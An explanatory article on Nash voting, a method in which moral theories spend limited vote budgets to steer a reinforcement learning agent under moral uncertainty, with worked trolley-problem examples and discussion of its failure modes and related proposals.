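# Nash Voting: Moral Theories Spending Vote Budgets to Guide Reinforcement Learning Agents

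## Moral uncertainty in an agent trained by reward

Nash voting is a way for a reinforcement learning agent to choose actions when its designers are unsure which moral theory is correct. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) proposed it. Each moral theory becomes a voter with a limited budget, which it spends for or against the actions open to the agent. The procedure addresses a practical problem with adding the theories' scores together. Because different theories score actions in different units, the result may depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

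### From one reward to several scores

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$, and the agent receives a number, the reward $R(s,a,s')$. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for picking an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run in the environment. This works very well for games like Go, where winning is all that matters. Designing a reward for a household robot is harder, because the robot can clean the floor perfectly but hurt the cat while doing it.

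Designers who were certain of one moral theory could base the agent's reward on it. Utilitarians would reward whatever produces the most well-being. Deontologists would reward following certain rules, such as a rule against lying, and many of them also consider causing a harm worse than failing to prevent one. No one has settled which kind of theory is right.

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all of this and still not know whether she is obliged to buy the nets. Her credence in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1, and her credences across all the theories she considers sum to 1. An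 artificial agent's designers supply its credences, from their own judgement or from a survey of the people affected, and Ecoffet and Lehman treat these credences as fixed.

One function per theory then replaces the single reward. The choice-worthiness function $W_i(s,a,s')$ is the score under theory $i$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in $s'$. If theory $i$ were the only one, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning, and the best policy would be the one with the highest total $W_i$ over the episode. With several theories there are several totals, but the agent can take only one action at a time.

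The running example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for $X$ people on the track, and the agent can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will hit one bystander. Ecoffet and Lehman built this as a gridworld, a small grid of tiles. The trolley moves one tile to the right at each step, and to divert it, the agent must be on the switch tile by the time the trolley reaches the fork. Under utilitarianism, every person harmed counts, while under this simple version of deontology, only harm that the agent causes counts.

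| | Switch (trolley hits 1) | Do nothing (trolley hits X) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, scores multiplied by 10 | −10 | 0 |

### Adding up the scores

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, think the problem of moral uncertainty is misconceived because what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on that person's beliefs about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* records the obvious reply that nobody has a list of the true principles and everybody has to act anyway. This applies especially to the designer of an agent, who has to replace the original reward with something.

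The simplest approach is to base the reward on the theory with the highest credence. But the agent's behaviour then depends on how its designers count theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under this rule, she should kill the one. She then notices that her "utilitarianism" covers two slightly different versions, and that she has 30% credence in each. The rival theory now has the highest credence, so she must not kill, although both versions of utilitarianism still support killing. The rule also ignores stakes. A theory with 49% credence has no influence, even if the proposed act is an atrocity under that theory and the choice matters little under the other.

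Maximising expected choice-worthiness, or MEC, avoids both faults by treating doubt about morality in the way that decision theory treats doubt about facts. The agent multiplies each theory's score by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest sum. In reinforcement learning this needs no new machinery, because the weighted sum can itself serve as the reward:

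$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i\, W_i(s,a,s')$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$. With five people on the track and credence split evenly between the two theories, switching scores $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times (-1) = -1$. Doing nothing scores $0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times 0 = -2.5$, so the agent throws the switch.

Multiplying deontology's scores by 10 gives switching a score of $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times (-10) = -5.5$, while doing nothing still scores −2.5, so the agent leaves the switch alone. At $X = 5$, MEC throws the switch when the credence in utilitarianism is above 20% with the original scores, but only when it is above about 71% with the multiplied scores.

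This is an objection to MEC because the two sets of scores describe the same moral view. Cardinal scores of this kind represent the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. For example, option B is exactly halfway between A and C if the theory ranks getting B for certain as equal to a coin toss between A and C. Multiplying every score by a positive number $k$ and adding a constant $c$ changes none of these comparisons. So deontology at −1 and deontology at −10 rank every option and every gamble the same way, and Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that neither version is more correct.

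### Whether a common scale exists

The trouble would go away if somebody could say how many units of deontological wrong equal one person harmed. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that anybody can. One of their examples pairs a utilitarianism that weighs pleasure against pain with a Kantian theory concerned with whether the agent uses people merely as means, and they see no scaling function that would bring the two together. Some theories hardly offer numbers in the first place. Kantian ethics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, does not hold that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. (Ecoffet and Lehman restrict themselves to theories with cardinal scores, and note that points awarded by rank can turn a bare ranking into scores.)

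Even similar moral theories can be hard to compare on one scale. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. The policy is better under total utilitarianism, since it doubles the sum of happiness, but worse under average utilitarianism. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, MEC recommends the policy to anyone less than 99.99999999% confident in the average view.

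MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless reject the general claim that theories are never comparable. For example, two forms of utilitarianism might agree about human welfare while only one also counts animals. The natural comparison gives a human life the same value on both, so more is at stake on the theory that includes animals. They also note that people make such comparisons in ordinary talk, as when they say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination. An argument that made all such comparisons meaningless would have an implausible conclusion. MacAskill and colleagues' clearest cases, though, involve theories with a shared part that can set a common scale, and the two theories in the trolley table have no agreed basis for one.

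In their discussion, Ecoffet and Lehman call the absence of a common scale an assumption, and they sketch a rival research programme, which they credit to Toby Ord, that would look for a universal one. Researchers could ask people directly whether lying is worse for deontology than five deaths are for utilitarianism, or ask what an agent should do at various credences and infer the scale from the answers. If either method worked, MEC and standard training algorithms might be enough. But the designers would then be uncertain about each theory's place on the scale as well as about which theory is true, and it is hard to see what evidence could favour deontology at −10 over deontology at −1 when both versions always prescribe the same actions.

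In practice, they recommend first using MEC to combine comparable theories into a single "virtual" theory, then voting among the theories that remain incomparable.

### Looking ahead under a shared policy

Moral philosophers usually write about options, such as saving a life. A robot's actions are more like turning a joint by three degrees, and a life saved may take hundreds of them. A theory's score for the immediate outcome is therefore a poor guide to how it should vote now. What matters is the total still to come, which Ecoffet and Lehman define as

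$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, d_i(0)\,W_i(s_0,a_0,s_1) + d_i(1)\,W_i(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \dots + d_i(N)\,W_i(s_N,a_N,s_{N+1}) \,\big], \quad s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a$$

Steps run from 0, the present, to $N$, the end of the episode. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected score under theory $i$ over those steps if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and then follows the policy $\pi$. Theory $i$'s factor $d_i(k)$ can discount what happens $k$ steps ahead. All the experiments in the paper use short episodes and set this factor to 1.

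The symbol $\pi$ stands for the shared policy that the agent follows, a compromise among all the theories, not the policy that theory $i$ would choose if it were in charge. The guard trolley problem shows why this distinction matters. In this problem, there is no switch. The agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but it must first lie to the guard who protects him.

| | Lie to the guard | Push the man | Trolley hits X |
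|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0 | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −0.5 | −4 | 0 |

Suppose $X$ is 5, the agent has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 60% in deontology, and it adds these scores as they stand, weighted by credence. Suppose also that each theory's forecast assumes that the theory will control the next step. Utilitarianism then scores lying at −1, since the push would follow, and not lying at −5. Deontology scores lying at −0.5, since no push would follow, and not lying at 0. The weighted sums are −0.7 for lying and −2 for not lying, so the agent lies. At the second step, pushing scores $0.4 \times (-1) + 0.6 \times (-4) = -2.8$ and not pushing scores −2, so the agent doesn't push. The trolley hits five people and the lie has achieved nothing. This outcome is no better than doing nothing under utilitarianism, and worse under deontology.

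When $Q_i$ is computed under the shared policy, the forecast for utilitarianism accounts for the agent's failure to push. Lying and honesty are then both worth −5 under utilitarianism, so utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer lying. The sums become −2.3 for lying and −2 for honesty, and the agent stays honest.

Researchers on multi-agent systems call this mistaken forecast the illusion of control. Q-learning, a standard training method, produces it by valuing each next state as if the agent will take the action that is best for the theory being trained. Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories' preferences this way and combined them by variance voting, which rescales the preferences before adding them. For many combinations of credence and $X$, the agent lied but did not push. This almost never happened when they instead trained on the action the shared policy actually takes next. It was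 also rare under Nash voting, and they attribute the exceptions under both methods to unstable training.

### Proportional Say and Arrow's theorem

If there is no common scale, the designers need another way to decide how much each theory counts. Ecoffet and Lehman propose Proportional Say, the principle that a theory's influence on the decision should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. Multiplying deontology's scores by 10, for example, should not affect the decision.

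The principle has a drawback when theories really are comparable. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a world of 100 humans and 800 animals, worth 100 to a utilitarian who counts only humans and 500 to one who also counts animals. Rescaling both theories to run from 0 to 100 makes the 100 humans worth only 20 to the second utilitarian, even though both utilitarians value humans equally. This is a good reason for the advice to merge comparable theories before any vote.

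Proportional Say suggests a vote in which each theory's credence serves as its share of the electorate. Ecoffet and Lehman list three conditions that a good voting system should meet. Non-dictatorship requires that the result not simply follow one theory fixed in advance. Pareto efficiency requires that if every theory prefers A to B, the agent does not choose B. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that if the agent chooses A rather than B, adding another option does not make it choose B. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no deterministic voting system can satisfy all three in general.

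The exact theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), applies to methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings of more than two options into one collective ranking. Its version of IIA is also a little different, in that the collective ranking of A against B may depend only on how the voters rank A against B. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to compare it between people. The designers face a similar problem with deontology and utilitarianism.

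For example, an agent might give equal credence to three theories. One ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. Two thirds of the credence favours A over B, two thirds favours B over C, and two thirds favours C over A, so whatever the agent picks, most of the credence favours another option. The theorem doesn't cover the classic trolley problem, which has only two options, but it would apply if a third were added.

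An agent could get around Arrow's theorem by drawing a moral theory at random, with probability equal to its credence in that theory, and following it. Ecoffet and Lehman reject this because of what the agent might do when it draws an improbable theory. In their example, the agent has 0.1% credence in a theory that says all technology is bad and the internet should be shut down permanently. If the agent draws again at every step and can always shut down the internet, the chance that it has done so after 1,000 steps is about 63%. Drawing only once per agent doesn't remove the risk, because different teams may deploy many agents, each with its own draw.

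That leaves deterministic voting, which must violate either Pareto efficiency or IIA in some cases unless it is a dictatorship. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies IIA but not Pareto efficiency, though they have no proof.

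## How Nash voting works

Nash voting gives every moral theory the same budget of votes for an episode and weights those votes in proportion to the theory's credence. Ecoffet and Lehman use it to implement Proportional Say.

### One time step

The procedure repeats the same four operations at every step of the episode:

1. Each theory $i$ casts a vote $V_i(s,a)$ on every action $a$ open to the agent in state $s$. A vote can be any number, positive for an action and negative against it.
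2. The votes have a cost. Under the rule that Ecoffet and Lehman mainly use, the cost is the total size of the votes regardless of sign, $\sum_a |V_i(s,a)|$.
3. If the cost is more than the theory has left, all its votes shrink by the same factor until they cost exactly what is left. The cost then comes off the budget.
4. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total:

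$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_i C_i\, V_i(s,a)$$

Budgets refill only when a new episode starts, so a theory that has spent everything has no influence on the remaining steps.

In their conference slides, Ecoffet and Lehman work through one step with two theories and two actions.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget before the vote | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Vote on doing nothing | 1 | −0.5 |
| Vote on switching | −2 | 1 |
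| Cost | 3 | 1.5 |
| Credence | 20% | 80% |
| Weighted vote on doing nothing | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Weighted vote on switching | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Budget after the vote | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Doing nothing gets a total of −0.2 and switching gets 0.4, so the agent throws the switch. Theory 1 spent twice as much as Theory 2 but lost because its credence is a quarter as large. All theories start an episode with the same budget, so the unequal budgets in the first row imply that the episode is under way and that Theory 2 has spent more so far.

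If both theories tried to cast the same votes again at the next step, neither would have enough budget left. Theory 1 has 0.5 left for votes that require 3, so its votes would shrink to a sixth of their size, and Theory 2's would shrink to two fifths. The totals would be about −0.13 for doing nothing and 0.25 for switching, and both budgets would then be empty. Each theory's voting strategy therefore has to cover when to use its budget as well as which actions to support.

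With only two actions, a vote against one has the same effect as a vote for the other. Negative votes matter more when there are several actions. In the gridworlds, the theories vote on four moves (up, down, left and right), and "switch" is shorthand for the moves that take the agent to the switch. A theory that objects to just one move can vote against it. If it could cast only positive votes, it would have to support the other three moves equally, which would use three times as much of its vote budget.

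### Equal budgets, weighted votes

Nash voting gives every theory the same budget, and the agent uses credence only when it counts the votes. Whether the results would differ if budgets were proportional to credence depends on the cost rule.

Suppose each theory $i$ has a budget $B$ for the episode, and let $U_i = C_i V_i$ be its votes $V_i$ weighted by its credence $C_i$. When the cost of a vote is its absolute value, the budget limits the sum of the theory's $|V_i|$ to $B$, which is the same as limiting the sum of its $|U_i|$ to $C_i B$. A theory with 20% credence and a budget of 10 therefore has the same power as a theory with unweighted votes and a budget of 2.

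Weighting votes by credence and scaling budgets by credence have different effects if the cost is the square of each vote. The budget then limits the sum of $V_i^2$ to $B$, which is the same as limiting the sum of $U_i^2$ to $C_i^2 B$. Weighting the votes is therefore equivalent to scaling the budget by the square of the credence. If designers scaled the budget by the credence itself, a theory's largest possible vote would grow only with the square root of its credence.

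Ecoffet and Lehman give an example of what would go wrong. An agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology faces a single trolley problem. The cost of votes is quadratic, budgets are proportional to credence, and for simplicity votes can only be positive. Each theory spends its whole budget on its favourite action. Utilitarianism casts $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ votes for switching and deontology casts $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$ for doing nothing, so the agent switches.

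The designer then learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of deontology, and assigns 20% credence to each. Both still favour doing nothing. Each can now cast $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ votes, for a total of about 0.89, against 0.77 for switching. The agent now does nothing, although the combined credence in deontology is still 40% and no theory's evaluation of the case has changed.

This is the problem of theory individuation, in which the result depends on how finely the designers divide up moral theories. It also affects the rule of following the theory with the highest credence, as in the case of the woman with two versions of utilitarianism. Here it arises because, under a quadratic cost, each additional vote uses more of the budget than the last. Two half-sized budgets therefore buy more votes than one whole budget, and splitting a theory into $n$ identical versions multiplies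 its votes by $\sqrt{n}$.

Weighting the votes removes the problem. With equal budgets of 1, each theory can cast one vote, and the weighted totals are 0.6 for switching and 0.4 for doing nothing. After the split, the totals are still 0.6 and $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. Ecoffet and Lehman chose to scale votes rather than budgets for this reason. The totals are guaranteed to stay the same only if the new versions vote as the original theory did.

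### The price of a vote

The absolute-value rule resembles cumulative voting, in which each voter has several votes and may put them all on one candidate or spread them across several. The quadratic rule resembles quadratic voting, in which casting two votes on an issue uses four credits and casting three uses nine. Neither system normally allows negative votes.

Under quadratic voting, a voter's tenth vote on an issue takes 19 credits, while the first vote on another issue takes one. This encourages voters to spread their credits according to how much they care about each issue. Under cumulative voting, every vote takes the same number of credits, so voters often do best by putting all their credits on one issue. Specialists in voting system design generally consider the quadratic rule better.

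The choice also affects how a theory should vote within a single step. Suppose a theory has one unit of budget and must vote on two actions. Under the absolute-value rule, it can give its preferred action a lead of 1, whether it spends the whole budget on a vote for that action or splits it between a vote for that action and a vote against the other. Under the quadratic rule, one vote for the preferred action still gives a lead of 1, but 0.71 votes for it and 0.71 against the other give a lead of 1.41.

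Ecoffet and Lehman nevertheless use the absolute-value rule for their main results because training was much more stable with it. This practical advantage may not carry over to other training methods.

### Training the theories to vote

Each theory has its own small neural network, which turns a description of the situation into a vote on each action. The description covers what is on each tile of the grid, the number $X$ of people on the track, the credences and the theory's remaining budget. The network's reward is the choice-worthiness that its own theory assigns to the action taken, whichever theory won the vote.

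During training, the network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the program draws the votes from it at random. In this way the network tries out many different votes. It then learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method that Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO makes choices that turned out better than expected more probable, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. It adjusts the network to maximize the average of

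$$\min\big(r\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the probability of the choice under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\hat{A}$ estimates how much better than expected the choice was. The clip function keeps $r$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a choice turned out better than expected, raising its probability by up to 20% increases the score, but raising it further does not. In Nash voting, the choice is a set of votes, and the agent's move also depends on the other theories' votes.

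The networks train together on the same episodes, competing to control one agent. Ecoffet and Lehman trained them for 10 million time steps, drawing $X$ at random between 1 and 10 and varying the credences. Because training covers many different credences, designers who later change their minds about a moral theory can enter new credences without retraining.

To show how credence affects behaviour, Ecoffet and Lehman ran the agent on 300 credence splits combined with 300 values of $X$ for each chart in the paper, or 90,000 episodes per chart, using the mean votes instead of random draws. Each method had only one training run per problem, so the charts are better evidence of what kinds of behaviour Nash voting can produce than of how reliably it produces them.

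### What "Nash" refers to

Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The players here are the moral theories, and a strategy is a rule for voting in every situation that may come up. The Nash bargaining solution, also due to John Nash, is a different idea and gives a rule for reaching agreements.

Suppose an episode consists of a single vote on the trolley problem with five people on the track. Each theory has a budget of 1, and the credences are 60% for utilitarianism and 40% for deontology. If each theory casts half a vote for its favourite action, the weighted totals are 0.3 for switching and 0.2 for doing nothing. This is not an equilibrium, because deontology could win by raising its vote to 0.8, which counts for 0.32. If both theories use their full budgets, the totals are 0.6 and 0.4. This is an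 equilibrium, because deontology can't win by voting differently and utilitarianism already has the outcome it prefers.

Training is meant to reach an equilibrium but does not guarantee one. Each network adapts to how the others currently vote while they are adapting too, and in some of Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments the votes never settled. The agent still acts in such cases, because some action always has the highest total. Its designers therefore can't tell from its smooth behavior whether the networks have learned good strategies or one of them is voting badly.

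### Where the scores and credences come from

Nash voting needs a numerical score for every outcome under every theory. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out that these scores are the only way to represent the preferences of Ecoffet and Lehman's theories. They give the example of a scale on which an injury scores −10 and a death −100, which makes ten injuries as bad as one death. Few people would accept that.

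In their own planner, each theory can use whatever kind of judgement suits it. A rule against theft can record only whether a plan breaks the law. The people responsible for the system rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences. The planner then builds an argument for each plan from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome of a rival plan counts as an attack on this argument if some theory judges both that the outcome is better and that the rival plan was the better choice before the outcome was known. A higher-ranked theory that favours the original plan blocks the attack. The planner adds up the attacks on each plan, weighted by the probability of the outcome attacked, and chooses the plan with the lowest sum.

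Kolker and colleagues tested this on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla, who may die without it. One theory was concerned with Hal's survival and another with Carla's. When the two theories ranked equally, the chosen plan put Carla at some risk. When the theory concerned with Carla's survival ranked higher, the plan put her at no risk.

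A ranking avoids the need for a common scale, but it can't show that one theory is only slightly more plausible than another. The higher-ranked theory wins every direct conflict with a lower-ranked one, however little it has at stake. The method also brings back the problem of theory individuation, because if a theory is split into two identical versions of equal rank, each of its attacks counts twice.

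Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, have a more basic doubt about numerical rewards. Moral reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and they doubt that these are just numbers that can always be added up. They think systems with several reward functions do better, but they object to ranking values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet for dinner, but in another situation the promise might matter more than the child's welfare. Nash voting avoids part of this criticism because it keeps the theories' scores separate and has no fixed order, but each theory still has to fit every consideration into one number.

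Somebody also has to supply the numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote theirs by hand, which is feasible for a trolley problem with two or three outcomes but not for a robot in a real home. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) get moral judgements from a language model instead. Their system, AMULED, prompts the model to judge each situation from five points of view: consequentialist, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. Each point of view yields degrees of belief about which action is best, and these sum to 1.

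AMULED combines the five sets of beliefs with an engineering method for merging readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to sets that diverge more from the others, and adjusts the weights for how much information each set carries. A formula called Dempster's rule then produces one combined belief for each action. That belief is used as a reward to further train an agent that has already learned its main task, with a penalty for straying too far from its original policy.

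In one test, a robot had to fetch milk from across a room, soothing crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. AMULED did this well, though a hand-written reward did better. In a driving game with people to rescue, the hand-written reward led to many rescues but also excessive collisions and lane changes, and AMULED balanced these goals better. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right and recommended moving right anyway. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better. Both models date from 2024, so these mistakes are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

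The way AMULED combines judgements is harder to defend. A moral theory that disagrees with four others may still be right, whereas a thermometer that does so is probably broken. Under Proportional Say, a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on how many other theories agree with it.

The remaining input is the credences, which Ecoffet and Lehman keep fixed, though they suggest that a future agent might revise them from experience. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that credences should vary with the situation, and even between actions. In their example, FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade, can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need.

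FROBO starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. Utilitarianism favours saving the insulin only because FROBO predicts that the blockade will last. FROBO has little time or computing power for such predictions, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when FROBO evaluates saving the insulin. This leaves 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, or about 13% and 87% after rescaling. For saving the patient, where the consequences are clear, the credences stay at 60% and 40%.

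Letting credences differ between actions can produce strange results. In a variant of the example, FROBO has 60% credence in a theory that assigns 1 to the insulin and 0 to the patient, and 40% in a theory that assigns them 4 and 3. The second theory uses a simple rule that needs no prediction to evaluate the patient's case, so FROBO's credence in it rises to 87% for that action only. MEC then gives the patient $0.87 \times 3 \approx 2.61$ and the insulin $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.2$, so FROBO saves the patient even though both theories rank the insulin higher.

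This violates Pareto efficiency. Szabo and Modgil accept the result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But FROBO is unsure how long the blockade will last, which is a question of fact. It could lower the expected number of lives the insulin will save instead of changing its credences in the moral theories.

Nash voting could handle some changes in credence, since its networks already take credences as inputs. Designers could safely change the credences between episodes if the new values stay within the range covered in training. Changes during an episode would require different training, because a theory whose credence is about to rise should save its budget until its votes count for more.

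## Where strategic voting goes wrong

Under Nash voting, a theory needs only enough votes to win, so its votes need not reflect how much it has at stake. In the simplest case, this turns the procedure into majority rule, as a short derivation from the rules shows.

Suppose an episode contains a single vote, the cost of a vote is its absolute value, and every theory has a budget of 1. A theory with credence $C$ above one half spends its whole budget on its favourite action, which gives that action $C$ weighted votes. The other theories have a combined credence of $1-C$. They can vote for a rival action, against the favourite, or both, but they can shift the gap between the two actions by at most $1-C$. The favourite therefore leads every rival by at least

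$$C-(1-C)=2C-1$$

This is positive whenever $C$ is above one half, so a theory with 51% credence wins however the others vote.

### My Favourite Theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following the theory with the highest credence. In a single vote, Nash voting gives the same result whenever one theory has more than half the credence, but it can give a different result when none does. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine somebody with 10% credence in egoism and 9% in each of ten versions of utilitarianism. My Favourite Theory recommends egoism here, but the ten versions would win a Nash vote by 0.9 to 0.1 wherever they agreed.

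The standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores stakes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, illustrates this with a choice between two options. The first is worth 5 under the theory with slightly more credence and 1 under its rival, and the second is worth 4 under both. Both My Favourite Theory and a single Nash vote result in the first option, which gains 1 under the theory with more credence but loses 3 under its rival.

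Gustafsson doesn't think this objection succeeds, because it compares 3 units on one theory's scale with 1 unit on another's. This reply doesn't answer Ecoffet and Lehman's complaint about stakes, even though they designed Nash voting for theories with no common scale. Their complaint concerns what happens when the stakes rise under one theory and stay the same under the other, which requires comparisons only within each theory. For example, ten people on the track is more serious than two by utilitarianism's own scores.

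Gustafsson's own objection also avoids comparisons between theories. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories and will soon learn of an argument that raises one of them to 60%. It will then face a choice like the one above, where the first option is worth 5 under the theory that gained credence and 1 under the other, and the second is worth 4 under both. My Favourite Theory always takes the first option. If a given theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument favours it, so the expected value of this plan under that theory is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$. The plan is therefore worse under each theory than always taking the second option. Nash voting leads to the same plan if the agent holds a single vote after learning of the argument, because the theory with 60% credence wins. Gustafsson argues that several other methods that avoid comparisons between theories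 have the same problem.

### Stakes insensitivity

Ecoffet and Lehman found complete stakes insensitivity in the classic trolley problem. The theory with the higher credence won at every value of $X$, the number of people on the track. Under utilitarianism, the difference between the two options is $X-1$, where $X$ need not be a whole number. This difference is 900 times as large at $X = 10$ as at $X = 1.01$, but utilitarianism needed a credence of about 50% to win in both cases.

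Unspent votes are worthless when the episode ends, so a theory might as well spend its whole budget on a decision that hardly matters to it.

Saving votes can benefit a theory if another decision is coming. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this by putting two trolley problems in each episode. After the first, the grid reset and the program drew a new $X$, but the budgets did not refill. If $X$ is 1.5 in the first round, utilitarianism loses only 0.5 by being outvoted. The average $X$ in the second round is 5.5, where it would lose 4.5, so it does better to save its votes. The trained agent showed some sensitivity to stakes in the first round, although the boundary between switching and doing nothing was ragged. In the last round, saving votes again has no benefit.

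Casella (2005) proposed a similar idea for committees, letting members store votes for later meetings, because under ordinary majority voting a majority with weak preferences beats a minority with strong ones. According to *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, members in equilibrium cast more votes on decisions they care more about. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) found in *Minorities and Storable Votes* that this lets a minority win occasionally.

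### No Compromise

The double trolley problem gives the agent a middle option. It can push a large man onto the track, throw a switch that sends the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Switch (trolley hits 2) | Do nothing (trolley hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered deontology (used only in training) | −1 | −4 | 0 |

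If $X$ is 10 and the credences are almost equal, throwing the switch looks like a good compromise. Compared with doing nothing, it achieves eight ninths of the improvement that a push would achieve under utilitarianism, and it avoids the worst outcome under deontology. But apart from minor artifacts, the agent in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiment never threw the switch under Nash voting. It pushed the man when utilitarianism had the higher credence and did nothing when deontology did.

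This flaw need not occur with more than two theories. The experiments involve two theories at a time, so one of them has at least half the credence. Suppose instead that one theory has 40% and two others have 30% each. The two smaller theories have different favourites but share a second choice, and both rank the largest theory's favourite last. If both spend their whole budgets on the shared second choice, it wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Neither gains by switching to its own favourite, because the largest theory's favourite would then win. These votes are a Nash equilibrium in which the agent takes an action that is no theory's first choice. Ecoffet and Lehman did not test whether trained networks would find such an equilibrium.

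Ecoffet and Lehman tested whether networks compromise more when they know less about their opponents. During training, each of two networks played a randomly assigned role: utilitarianism, deontology or the artificial "altered deontology" in the table. Each network knew its own role but not the other's. In later tests of utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent occasionally threw the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman concluded that No Compromise is partly due to tactical voting, and cited this as a reason to prefer variance voting, where theories can't choose their votes.

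In a single vote, however, a theory with more than half the credence can win by backing its favourite against any opponent, so hiding the opponent's role should make no difference. Hiding it could matter in the gridworld, where the agent makes several moves and the theories must decide when to spend their budgets. But training was unstable in this experiment, so some of the compromises may be bad voting. Ecoffet and Lehman give that explanation for the compromises they saw with a quadratic cost, since the agent also lied to the guard under that rule without then pushing the man.

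### Bankrupting a rival

In an episode with several decisions, a theory may also gain by making its rivals use up their budgets. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that theories might steer the agent into situations where a rival has a lot to lose and must spend heavily to protect itself. They did not investigate whether this happens, but a small example shows how it could.

Suppose deontology has 60% credence, utilitarianism has 40%, each has a budget of 1, and two votes remain. The first vote decides whether to push a man, which deontology needs to prevent. Utilitarianism can put at most 0.4 weighted votes behind the push, so deontology must spend slightly more than two thirds of its budget to be certain of blocking it ($0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.4$). If utilitarianism spends nothing, it enters the second vote with 0.4 weighted votes against just under 0.2 for deontology, and wins. Utilitarianism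 thus has a reason to bring the agent within reach of the man even if no push follows.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation in multi-agent learning might help. These methods require that both sides can gain from cooperating. If deontology has more at stake in the first vote and utilitarianism in the second, each could concede the vote it cares less about, and both would be better off. If they have equally strong and opposite interests in both votes, they have nothing to trade.

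### Unstable training

Ecoffet and Lehman charted the agent's behaviour every 500,000 training steps, which gave 20 charts per run. Under Nash voting, the charts kept changing in the guard trolley problem, the two-round classic problem and the experiment with unknown opponents. The worst case was a two-round version of the double trolley problem, which they left out of the main text. The votes there never settled, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

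One possible explanation is that some of these games have no equilibrium in fixed votes. In the example with credences of 60% and 40%, suppose deontology needs to win both votes while utilitarianism needs only one. If deontology always commits less than 0.4 weighted votes to the first decision, utilitarianism can outbid it there. If deontology always commits 0.4 or more, utilitarianism can save its budget and win the second. Utilitarianism can't use a fixed plan either, because deontology can slightly outbid it in the first vote and still have more left for the second. Each theory can exploit the other if its votes are predictable, so both have to vote at random to some extent.

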